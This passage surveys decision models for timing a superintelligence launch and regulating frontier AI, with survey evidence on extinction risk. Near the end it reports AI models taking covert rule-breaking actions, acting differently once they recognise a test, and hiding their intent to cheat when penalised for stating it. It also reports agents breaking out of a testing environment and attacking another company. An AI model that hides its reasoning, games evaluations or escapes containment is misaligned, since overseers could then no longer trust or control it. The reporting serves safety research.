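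Pessimism about the tests themselves can either bring the launch forward or delay it. A planner who fears that a dangerous system might learn to pass the tests would treat them as worthless, and Bostrom compares his results with those for a planner who has no tests. If progress in the middle stage is 5% a year, the planner launches after 3.9 years on average without tests and 5.1 years with them, so doubting the tests brings the launch forward by more than a year. If progress is 10% a year, the averages are 6.3 years without tests and 4.2 with them, so doubting the tests delays the launch by about two years.

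Tests improve the outcome in all eight of his scenarios, but never by more than 4%. He attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are weak and infrequent. He adds that the tests' value depends on whether the people in charge will base their decisions on the results.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

Many readers objected less to the model's arithmetic than to what it counts. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom points out that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people to care about them. Haggstrom also objects that the model counts well-being and ignores most of what people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. His strongest complaint is that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He would require a solid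 majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.

Bostrom answered similar objections in the discussion below the online version of his paper. He regards counting only living people as one part of a more complicated ethics, which he thinks philosophers can study one part at a time. He doesn't claim it is the correct view, or the one he would endorse overall. He also addressed the question of who decides, replying that a patient can have the final word on surgery and still want someone to work out the odds.

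This is a fair defense of the exercise, but it means the numbers apply only to people who accept that part of his ethics. One reader showed how sensitive the numbers are to it by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a 50% risk and 10% progress, they could then delay the launch from 9.4 years away to 19.6, which would cut the transition risk at launch from 19% to 6%. A modest concern for the future therefore changes the date as much as most of the pessimistic inputs do.

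One reader objected to the 97% threshold. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the transition risk to mean the expected share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. The reader noted that killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement in the model, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Few people would accept such a trade, which suggests that average life expectancy is the wrong measure when the gains and losses fall on different people.

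With Bostrom's curve and no discounting, risk aversion lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%. A planner would reject an even chance of 1,400 years of life or immediate death only if they valued a life in proportion to its length raised to a power below about 0.2, far outside the range Bostrom takes from health economics. He also points out that some people have less to lose from an early launch than others. Giving extra weight to the worst off, who tend to be older, sicker or poorer and so have less to lose, would probably make the best date earlier, but it would not justify a launch that kills almost everyone.

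Age makes a large difference in the formula. With a 50% risk and 10% progress, a group that expects 10 more years of life would wait about four months, while a group that expects 60 more years would wait almost 13 years. Bostrom raises the worry that this could lead to repeated postponement. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades, each group may leave the decision to successors with the same preference. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

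He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, and he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. In his basic model, delay could not go on forever, because the risk keeps falling until even a young group accepts it. Endless delay becomes a real danger if safety progress stalls at a level of risk that the old would accept and the young would not.

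Another reader applied the argument to earlier generations. If each had gambled everything on a small chance of immortality, humanity would probably have died out long ago. People alive today exist because their ancestors did not take such gambles, and a model that counts only the living leaves out that fact.

### How much extinction risk growth is worth

The remaining models come from economists and concern economic growth as well as survival. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how long a society should run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, and society should accept much more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

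A simplified version with invented figures shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. The planner runs the AI for some number of years, then stops, and people keep the gains. A year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. The planner weighs the chance of surviving against how good life is afterward.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Years of running AI | Total chance of extinction |
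|---|---|---|
| slowly (value grows with the logarithm of consumption) | 40 | 33% |
| faster (curvature of 2) | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| faster still (curvature of 3) | 2.4 | 2.4% |

*Curvature* measures how quickly the benefit of another dollar shrinks. The logarithm has a curvature of 1, which means that doubling income always adds the same amount to well-being, so there is always a reason to grow richer. At a curvature of 2, even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is now, and the planner would accept a one-time risk of at most 14% to get it.

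The acceptable risk is higher if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years do not lose value as people gain more of them, the way extra dollars do. If AI also doubled how long people live, the highest acceptable risk in that single gamble would rise from 14% to 57%. Bostrom's model gives such high thresholds partly because extra life is the only benefit in its basic version.

Ambiguity aversion has a simpler effect here than in the launch model. With logarithmic value, the best running time is 1/h − 6/g, where h is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the extra growth. If h might be as high as 1.7%, or g as low as 6%, an ambiguity-averse planner never runs the AI. Pessimism about the danger and pessimism about the benefit both favor stopping, because a society without AI faces no danger in this model. If the model included a background hazard that AI could remove, there would again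 be a reason to hurry.

### When faster growth is safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later developed further with Philip Trammell, starts from a society already in danger. In Bostrom's account of the 2020 version, humanity is advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and safety matters more, so they spend more of their resources on safety. Faster growth can then raise the risk for a while but lower the total risk, because society gets through the dangerous period sooner.

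Suppose the dangerous period carries a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and lasts 50 years at the normal rate of growth. The total risk is then 39%. If society grows twice as fast and passes through the same period in 25 years, the total risk is 22%. Even if faster growth raised the yearly chance to 1.5%, the total would be 31%.

The result depends on the danger being a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the dangerous period lasts. If the danger comes from step risks posed by new technologies, faster growth doesn't change the total risk. If protection depends more on years of research than on money, faster growth increases the total risk. In the example, growing twice as fast stops being worthwhile once it more than doubles the yearly danger.

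A planner who does not know which kind of danger dominates has no single worst case to plan for. If growth is slow, the worst case is long exposure to state risks, and if growth is fast, it is taking a step before anyone has made it safe. This resembles the choice between accounts A and B, where the maxmin planner chose an intermediate date that was best under neither account.

### Adopting a technology gradually

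All these models treat the launch, or the decision to stop, as happening at one moment. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman instead let society adopt a technology sector by sector while it learns whether the technology is dangerous. They find that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up over time. Faster productivity growth in the technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows with productivity.

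The reason for speeding up is that time without a disaster is evidence of safety. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 20% a year. After five years without a disaster, they would lower that chance to 8%, and after ten years to 3%. Sectors that were too risky to convert at the start may then be worth converting.

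In this setting, ambiguity aversion should normally slow adoption. A planner who suspects that dangers take longer to show up learns less from each quiet year, and one who starts with a higher belief in danger needs more quiet years before adopting. If the danger showed up at a rate of 5% a year instead of 20%, ten quiet years would lower the planner's belief in it only from 20% to 13%. Nothing in this setting favors faster adoption, because the main cost of waiting is lost output, and a society that waits can still adopt later.

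Two changes would reverse this. If society faced other dangers while it waited, and the technology could remove them, pessimism about those dangers would favor faster adoption, as it does in the launch model. And if the danger appeared only once the technology was fully in use, years of partial adoption without a disaster would reveal little about it. This may be true of superintelligence, since watching a system that is too weak to take control does not show what it would do if it were strong enough.

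## Models that must keep a promise however unproductive safety research is

The planners in Bostrom's simulations maximize an average, such as expected years of life. A government might instead want to make a promise it can keep even if it is badly wrong about a quantity nobody can measure. Like the maxmin rule, such a promise depends on the worst case the government cannot rule out, but that case only has to pass a fixed test, not be as good as possible. When the unknown quantity is the productivity of safety research, this difference can turn a reason to launch into a reason to wait.

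### A ceiling and a deadline

Gan works out when a regulator can make such a promise. As in the monthly pause calculation described earlier, one AI company goes through a dangerous period that lasts 18 months at full speed. Its computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, 45% of that power goes to customers, 50% to capability research (which produces stronger systems) and 5% to safety research.

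The danger in any month is

monthly hazard = (h + b)·e^(−S)

The danger of having the current system in use is h, a state risk, and the danger of building a stronger system that month is b, a step risk. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each additional 0.69 of it halves the hazard, and knowledge gained early lowers the hazard from every later system.

The regulator promises to cap this monthly hazard and to limit delay. The AI Futures Project suggested a cap of, for example, 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. Gan's cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The limit on delay is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. This limit represents the threat from a rival, which the AI Futures Project thinks would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped.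 It applies to every level because a rival could take the lead at any of them.

In the launch model, the risk from waiting builds up gradually, at the rate of the background hazard. Under Gan's deadline, a rival poses no problem for the first 12 months of delay, but any longer delay breaks the promise.

The inputs are again the AI Futures Project's judgments, most importantly here that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 40% if the government capped each company's risk. To estimate how productive safety research is, Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive research must be for that pause to produce the same fall in risk. At this "fitted productivity", a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Later productivities are multiples of the fitted value, so 0.5 means research that works half as well.

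### How productive safety research has to be

Without any safety knowledge, the last system in the scenario would have a hazard of 2.82 a month from use alone, so a catastrophe would come after about eleven days on average. This hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety and research productivity matches the fitted figure, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is 17.2 months.

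The deadline leaves 30 months, which are the original 18 plus 12 of delay. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives the 0.57 below which, as the earlier discussion of bounds noted, no policy can keep both promises. In general, both promises require a productivity of at least

ln(h₁/c) / (M·(T₀ + L))

where h₁ is the last system's unprotected hazard from use, c is the ceiling, and M is the most knowledge the company can gain in a month at the fitted productivity, about 0.236. T₀ is the length of development at full speed, and L is the delay the deadline allows.

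Under the formula, stricter promises require more productive safety research. Halving the ceiling raises the required productivity from 0.57 to 0.67. Shortening the allowed delay to six months raises it to 0.72, and lengthening it to two years lowers it to 0.41. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the same ceiling would require only 0.35. Gan's bound stays at 0.57 for a lower risk only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion.

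The bound is favorable to the regulator because it assumes that the company can spend all its computing power on safety for 30 months and still develop its systems. Real policies need safety research to be more productive than the bound implies.

### Learning first

Gan's main policy comes close to the bound. For the first 12 months, the company stops improving its systems and puts all its computing power into safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of it instead of half, and put the rest into safety.

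This policy needs a research productivity of at least 0.69 to keep the promise. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy can keep it. At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed benchmark. This comparison understates the gain because the benchmark assumes the fitted productivity, which is higher. If research were half as productive as the fitted value and the underlying dangers were the same, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would be 93.5%.

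To provide this safety, the company gives customers no service for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Versions with smaller losses for customers need more productive research.

| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe at the fitted productivity | Loss to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then give safety all spare computing power | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
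| Learn for 7.5 months, then give safety 40% | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |
| Learn for 12 months, then give safety the usual 5% | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |

The last policy breaks the ceiling even if the fitted figure is exactly right. A regulator who rules out low productivity can therefore make the promise with much less sacrifice. This makes the value of evidence about safety research easy to state, though little such evidence exists so far.

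Learning first also relies on the optimistic assumption that knowledge gained from a weak system protects a much stronger one. If half of that knowledge is lost, the policy needs a productivity of 1.07, so it fails at the fitted figure. If the productivity of safety research triples as systems improve, the lower bound falls to 0.22, while learning first still needs 0.64. A better policy might work between those two figures, but Gan does not identify one.

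When both changes hold, the company does better to develop first and pause later. For a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety, the best starting date is month 9, and the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45. The ceiling can rule this out, because a late pause cannot reduce the danger in months that have already passed. At a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses starting between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep both promises. Earlier ones produce too little lasting knowledge. At the original ceiling, no 12-month pause of this kind is enough.

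### What a month of pause is worth

A pause can break the ceiling and still lower total danger. Its effect on that total follows from the value of a month's pause given earlier, v = mA − w, where m is the knowledge gained, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the hazard during the pause. A pause stops step risks while it lasts, so w includes only the danger of use.

For a pause of d months, the hazard of standing still falls as knowledge grows. The pause therefore adds less exposure than d months at the starting rate. It adds w·D, where

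D = (1 − e^(−md))/m

Afterward the company repeats its original path with more knowledge, which removes a share 1 − e^(−md) of the hazard A. Together, the two effects change the total hazard by −D·(mA − w). At the start of the scenario, a 12-month pause counts as 7.5 effective months, each of which lowers the total hazard by 0.117. The pause cuts the total hazard from 1.39 to 0.51, which corresponds to the fall in risk from 75% to 40% that Gan used to fit the productivity.

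If research yields no knowledge, m is 0 and the formula reduces to an increase of w·d, so a pause only adds danger. At the start the increase is small because the systems are weak, and a 12-month pause raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 75.7%. Just before the end, a one-month pause would raise it to 86%.

How much pessimism about research matters therefore depends on the date. A pause is worthwhile if m is greater than w/A, which at the start is about a fiftieth of the fitted rate, so a regulator would have to be extremely pessimistic to reject a pause then. After month 15.9, the turning point given earlier, even the fitted rate is too low to justify a pause.

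The formula also assumes that the company resumes at its old pace. If it instead resumes with its usual share of a larger stock of computing power, it passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause at the start then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research makes no progress, while a pause after month 12.8 raises it. This result assumes that doubling the pace of development at most doubles the danger per month. If it more than doubles the danger, catching up after a pause could cancel the gain.

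### When keeping the ceiling raises the total danger

A company that must stay under the ceiling slows down whenever its systems would exceed it, and moves the freed computing power into safety research. At the fitted research productivity, this uses all 12 months of allowed delay. At half that productivity it takes 25 months, and at a quarter it takes 52, so as research becomes less productive, the company exceeds the allowed delay long before the ceiling becomes impossible to meet.

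The ceiling can also raise the total chance of catastrophe, because it lowers the monthly hazard but makes it last for many more months. When Gan rescales the dangers so that full speed always carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, keeping the ceiling raises the chance to 82% at half the fitted productivity and to 95% at a quarter. If he instead holds the underlying dangers fixed, the ceiling lowers the chance from 93.5% to 88.1% at half productivity and raises it by less than a point at a quarter. The size and sometimes the direction of the effect depend on the method, but the ceiling does not reliably limit total danger under either one. Even if the company kept both promises, a hazard at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe.

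The launch model shows the same contrast more simply. The table uses the earlier values, with a transition risk of 20% today, a background hazard of 0.2% a year and u at 0. It compares a planner who maximizes the chance of a good future with one who promises not to launch until the transition risk has fallen to 3.8%, the best level at the central rate of safety progress.

| Risk-reduction rate (r) | Date that maximizes survival | Chance of a good future | Date that meets the 3.8% limit | Chance of a good future |
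|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 33 years | 90% | 33 years | 90% |
| 2.5% a year | 40 years | 86% | 66 years | 84% |
| 1% a year | 18 years | 80% | 165 years | 69% |
| 0.5% a year | now | 80% | 330 years | 50% |

The planner with a limit always waits longer when research is slower, and she never launches if research achieves nothing. The planner who maximizes survival still launches eventually. If the planner with a limit also has to launch within 50 years, she can meet both the limit and the deadline only if research lowers the risk by at least 3.3% a year.

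A fixed limit on the danger of the launch does not depend on how productive the planner thinks safety research is, and outsiders can check it against one number. The planner who launches immediately, by contrast, must be willing to impose a 20% chance of catastrophe because she thinks safety research is nearly useless, and she could be wrong. But a fixed limit ignores the danger of waiting. Gan mentions limiting the total hazard instead, which would bound the chance of catastrophe directly but would still require safety research to finish by the deadline.

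Rules that fix how a company divides its computing power avoid open-ended delay. One such rule gives 7.7% to capability research and 25% to safety research. Under it, development ends after 30 months however productive safety research is, and only the danger varies with that productivity. With full-speed risk again held at 75% and safety research a quarter as productive as the fitted value, this rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 15 percentage points, while the ceiling raises it by 20. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance by about 5 points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous system.

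A regulator could also increase safety research without delaying AI capabilities. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan limits how much service customers may lose and minimizes risk within that limit. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the initial risk is lower. The company still reaches every level of capability on its original date, but customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months. For a regulator who fears both the launch and the wait, this may be more attractive than any change of date, though it leaves much more risk than learning first does.

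### The rival behind the deadline

A rival's speed depends on what others do, but the 12-month deadline treats it as fixed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models three competing companies that each choose how much computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake, but arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize.

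In Gan's model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the companies' joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that companies choose the 18-month speed, but the 69 months are a result of the model. At racing speed, another month of delay would cut the total hazard by 0.083. Companies are impatient and each bears only part of the danger it creates, but this cannot explain why they don't accept the delay, so most of the pressure to race comes from the contest itself. If one company slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

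A regulator who could bind all the companies could therefore allow a much longer delay. With 69 months available instead of 30, the formula for the two promises would require a productivity of only 0.25. But the benefit of coordination depends on how productive safety research is. If research is completely unproductive, slower development adds months of exposure without making later systems safer, and the companies lose the main safety reason for agreeing to slow down.

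### When the regulator does not know the company

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator knows the odds that the technology is harmful but is unsure about the company. Evidence can come from expanding the technology, which is irreversible, or from the passage of time.

A one-period example with invented numbers shows why a cap works well. Suppose the technology has an 80% chance of being beneficial. Deploying an amount x is worth x to society if the technology is beneficial and −x² if it is harmful. The company receives the whole benefit but bears only half the harm. If nobody learns anything more, the best amount for society is 2, which is worth 0.8 on average. The company would deploy 4, which is worth 0 to society on average.

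Now suppose the company privately learns more. It has a one-in-five chance of concluding that the probability of benefit is only 60%, and otherwise concludes 85%. With a cap of 2, the pessimistic company stops at 1.5, which society also prefers to 2. The optimistic company wants to deploy 5.7 but has to stop at 2. Society's average rises to 0.88. Because the company is more eager than society, it slows down voluntarily only when society would want it to. The worst case for the regulator is a company that learns nothing, and the cap already gives her the best result for that case.

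With many periods, the cap becomes an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator sets the cap at the amount she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule has a better worst case over what the company might learn and want. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only rule with this worst case that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The maxmin planner who kept postponing her launch had no such assurance, because she was uncertain about the dangers themselves.

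In their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation*, learning comes mainly from developing the technology. The regulator sets the fixed tax so that a company expecting to learn nothing is just willing to take part. Within the limit on total development, the company pays no extra tax for further research, so the tax does not push it to stop too early. The limit protects against a company that becomes slightly more optimistic as time passes without a disaster and wants to continue when the regulator would not. Under a tax that rises steadily with development, this optimism can lead to unlimited losses in the worst case. If the regulator learns too, she should move the limit only when her own beliefs change.

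These results favor slower development than the company would choose, but not because the regulator is unsure how dangerous the technology is. In the example, a maxmin regulator who could not rule out a 60% chance of benefit would lower the cap from 2 to 0.75. Pessimism about the danger always favors caution here, because the only harm in waiting is that the benefits are delayed.

In the version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model where harms become fixable over time, slower development also leaves more time to reduce them. A regulator who did not know how quickly harms become fixable would face the problem in Gan's model, which Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems do not cover.

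## Forecasts and records: how wide the uncertainty is for each quantity

Applying the maxmin rule or a regulator's guarantee to superintelligence requires a worst plausible value for each quantity in the model. Surveys and forecasts show what informed people believe. Historical records are harder to dispute because they show how often something has happened, but they provide little evidence about new dangers and none about a launch that has never taken place.

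### Transition risk

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. It received 2,052 replies and analyzed 1,580 of them.

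AI Impacts asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species," with no time limit. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the same question from 1,321 researchers was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

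For a cautious planner, the spread of estimates matters more than the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the latest survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, with some answers as high as 100%. The condition for waiting uses the odds p0/(1 − p0), which are 33 times as high at the upper quartile as at the lower one. The researchers also disagree about pace. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

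The estimates depend on who answers. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Before a public event at Harvard, the self-selected audience's average estimate was 50.5%.

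*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

These figures differ somewhat from p0, the risk of a launch today, because a researcher who answers 10% is thinking of a launch at some later date, after more safety work. In the same survey, the median date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, 18 years after the survey. If the launch comes then and the risk falls by 5% a year until it does, a 10% risk at launch means a risk of about 25% at the time of the survey. If the risk falls by 2% a year, the earlier risk is about 14%. So for a given forecast of risk at launch,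 faster safety progress implies a higher risk today, and the planner should not combine the highest p0 from one assumption with the lowest r from another.

Answers may also include the chance that governments step in. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually accurate record) both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Someone who expects governments to block most dangerous launches could put the risk at 10% while thinking that an unrestricted launch would carry a 30% risk.

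The institute asked about a different event, a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This definition excludes disempowerment without mass death but includes disasters from which civilization could recover. The median expert's forecasts depended on how fast AI advances by 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
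|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, half of the 10% falls after 2050. These experts apparently do not expect one launch to determine the outcome, and they treat AI partly as a state risk that builds up over decades. The launch model cannot represent that part of the danger because it assumes a successful launch ends the danger.

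Further study does not seem to close the gap between forecasters. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer, but one of the best they found would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

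Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analyzed forecasts about many aspects of AI in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They found that disagreement among experts accounts for roughly half of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. A planner who uses only the median expert's forecast and error bars therefore misses about half of the variation.

Collecting more answers will not necessarily reduce the uncertainty. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered AI Impacts' question. Their answers cluster near 10%, but the models learned from overlapping text, so the answers are closer to one opinion repeated than to 241 independent ones.

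The AI Futures Project's 75% chance of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff is well above the survey's upper quartile, and a planner could reasonably use either as her highest p0. She should hesitate to use the survey's highest answer, because one of the 1,580 respondents would then determine her choice. If she cannot rule out a risk of 100%, she will always wait as long as safety research achieves anything.

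### Background hazard

*Homo sapiens* has survived natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had carried a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been e^(−200,000/14,000), or less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would have been about 10%. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this argument in 2019 to put an upper limit of about 0.007% a year on natural extinction risk, without relying on anyone's opinion.

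People can only look back on a history they survived, so it might look safe even if the danger had been high. Extinctions of other mammals are not subject to this bias, because people are around to observe them. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which supports a low rate of natural extinction. Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses Ord's estimate of natural existential risk, which is 1 in 10,000 a century.

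Human-made dangers have a much shorter record. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years without destroying civilization. Even with a hazard of 3.7% a year, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of surviving that long, so the record cannot exclude that rate by the usual statistical standard. At that rate, civilization would have less than a 3% chance of lasting another century. Hardly anyone believes the hazard is that high, but their doubts rest on judgment rather than the record.

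Forecasters give much lower figures. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the results of the institute's 2022 tournament. The median superforecaster saw a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would cause a catastrophe on the same scale by 2100, 0.8% for engineered pathogens, 2.13% for AI, and 9.05% for all causes together. The tournament's AI experts put the AI figure at 12%.

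In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert who assumed rapid AI progress put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. Subtracting medians is inexact, but it suggests a risk of about 5% from all other causes, or 0.07% a year. The slow scenario gives a similar figure. The median expert in that scenario attributes roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, so if the risk from AI is 2%, the risk from other causes is nearly 5%.

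A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity might not end civilization. If one in ten such catastrophes did, the hazard that matters to a planner who counts only the long run would be about 0.007% a year, similar to the upper bound on the natural extinction rate. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics over a century, together imply a higher hazard of about 0.03% a year. A maximum δ of 0.07% is therefore high relative to these forecasts, but the nuclear record alone would allow a value more than fifty times larger.

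Whether the worst case should include ordinary deaths is a question of values. Someone who counts only people now alive would use a death rate of 2.5% a year, about 36 times the forecasters' figure. More research on pandemics or nuclear war cannot resolve that difference.

A rival's launch is harder to place. As Gan reports, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Suppose rivals launch at a rate λ a year and their launch would fail with probability q. A planner who cares only about the survival of humanity, and not about who launches, should wait another year if

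r·p > δ(1 − p) + λ(q − p)

where p is the current risk of her own launch. The last term is the cost of letting the rival go first, and it is zero if the rival is equally careful. If the rival's launch carries a risk of 30%, hers carries 25% and λ is 1, she loses about five percentage points for each year of waiting, so safety research has to cut her risk by more than 20% a year. If the rival is *more* careful, its launch becomes a reason to wait.

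A government that regards a rival's victory as equal to a catastrophe risks losing its whole chance of a successful launch if it waits. At a risk of 25%, it would launch at once unless safety research could reduce the risk at a rate of more than 300% a year. Its worst case is a poor guide to the danger to humanity, but governments in a race may reason this way.

### Safety progress

All estimates of r are guesses. In 2022, McAleese reasoned that a launch with no safety work might carry a 90% risk and that Ord's 10% estimate assumed a serious effort, so he put the risk at the time at 50%. He guessed that each year of research would remove about one percentage point, or roughly 2% of the risk in the first year, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. He called his estimates very uncertain and needed only the right order of magnitude, which means r could be as low as 0.2%.

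How long a planner waits also depends on the assumed form of the decline in risk. With a starting risk of 50% and a background hazard of 0.07% a year, a planner who expects the risk to fall by one percentage point a year waits 50 years, until it is gone. A planner who expects it to fall by 2% of its current level each year waits 135 years. The two declines are the same in the first year, but the second slows as the risk gets smaller.

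The AI Futures Project's judgments are far more optimistic about how much extra time would help. They imply that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. In the launch model, that corresponds to an r of about 63% a year, more than thirty times McAleese's figure. The two estimates refer to different periods, since McAleese had in mind research on the weak systems of 2022 and the AI Futures Project research with very capable ones. The burst of progress that Bostrom expects, if it comes, would explain part of the difference.

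Laboratory results don't measure r directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions that break its developers' rules. The rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. If the chance of catastrophe had fallen in proportion, this one method would have removed 97% of the transition risk, which no one claims. The trained model also recognized more often that it was in a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. To estimate r from this result, researchers would need to know how much of the danger comes from this kind of behavior and whether the training would still work on a far more capable system.

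Safety methods can also become less useful. Developers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which sometimes reveals an intention to cheat. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalized a model for expressing such intentions, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. If ordinary training has the same effect, the transition risk could rise while developers wait. That would make r negative, a case the planner in the launch model has not yet considered. She would then launch now or, if she values the present enough, never.

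NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* recalls that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke out of their testing environment and attacked another AI company. The developer's containment failed, so p0 is probably higher than someone who trusted that containment believed. But engineers now have a real failure to study, and companies are under more pressure to spend on safety, which could raise r. AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute had finished collecting their answers before the attack, so their figures don't reflect it.

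Repeated surveys offer another way to estimate r, though a poor one. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042. Launching five years earlier would give safety researchers five fewer years, so the risk at launch should rise by a factor of e^(5r). The median risk doubled, which would require an r of about 14%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, which would require about 2.4%. Different people answered in the two years, and many of them probably rounded, so these surveys provide little information about r.

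Forecasters have a record on questions that resolve quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that for tests related to AI research, the median forecast was mostly accurate. In the same group, three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Their accuracy is a reason to take their predicted dates seriously, but it is much weaker evidence for their risk estimates, because predicting a test score a year ahead requires no view on whether researchers can control a system that does not exist yet.

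### Futures that are bad but survivable

V averages over everything that can follow a successful launch, so a planner has to know how likely the bad futures are and how long they would last. Surveys offer some evidence of how likely they are. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news outlet Cybernews, in which 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good, 19.4% expected it to be somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. The sample is small, and the "extremely negative" group may include people who expect extinction.

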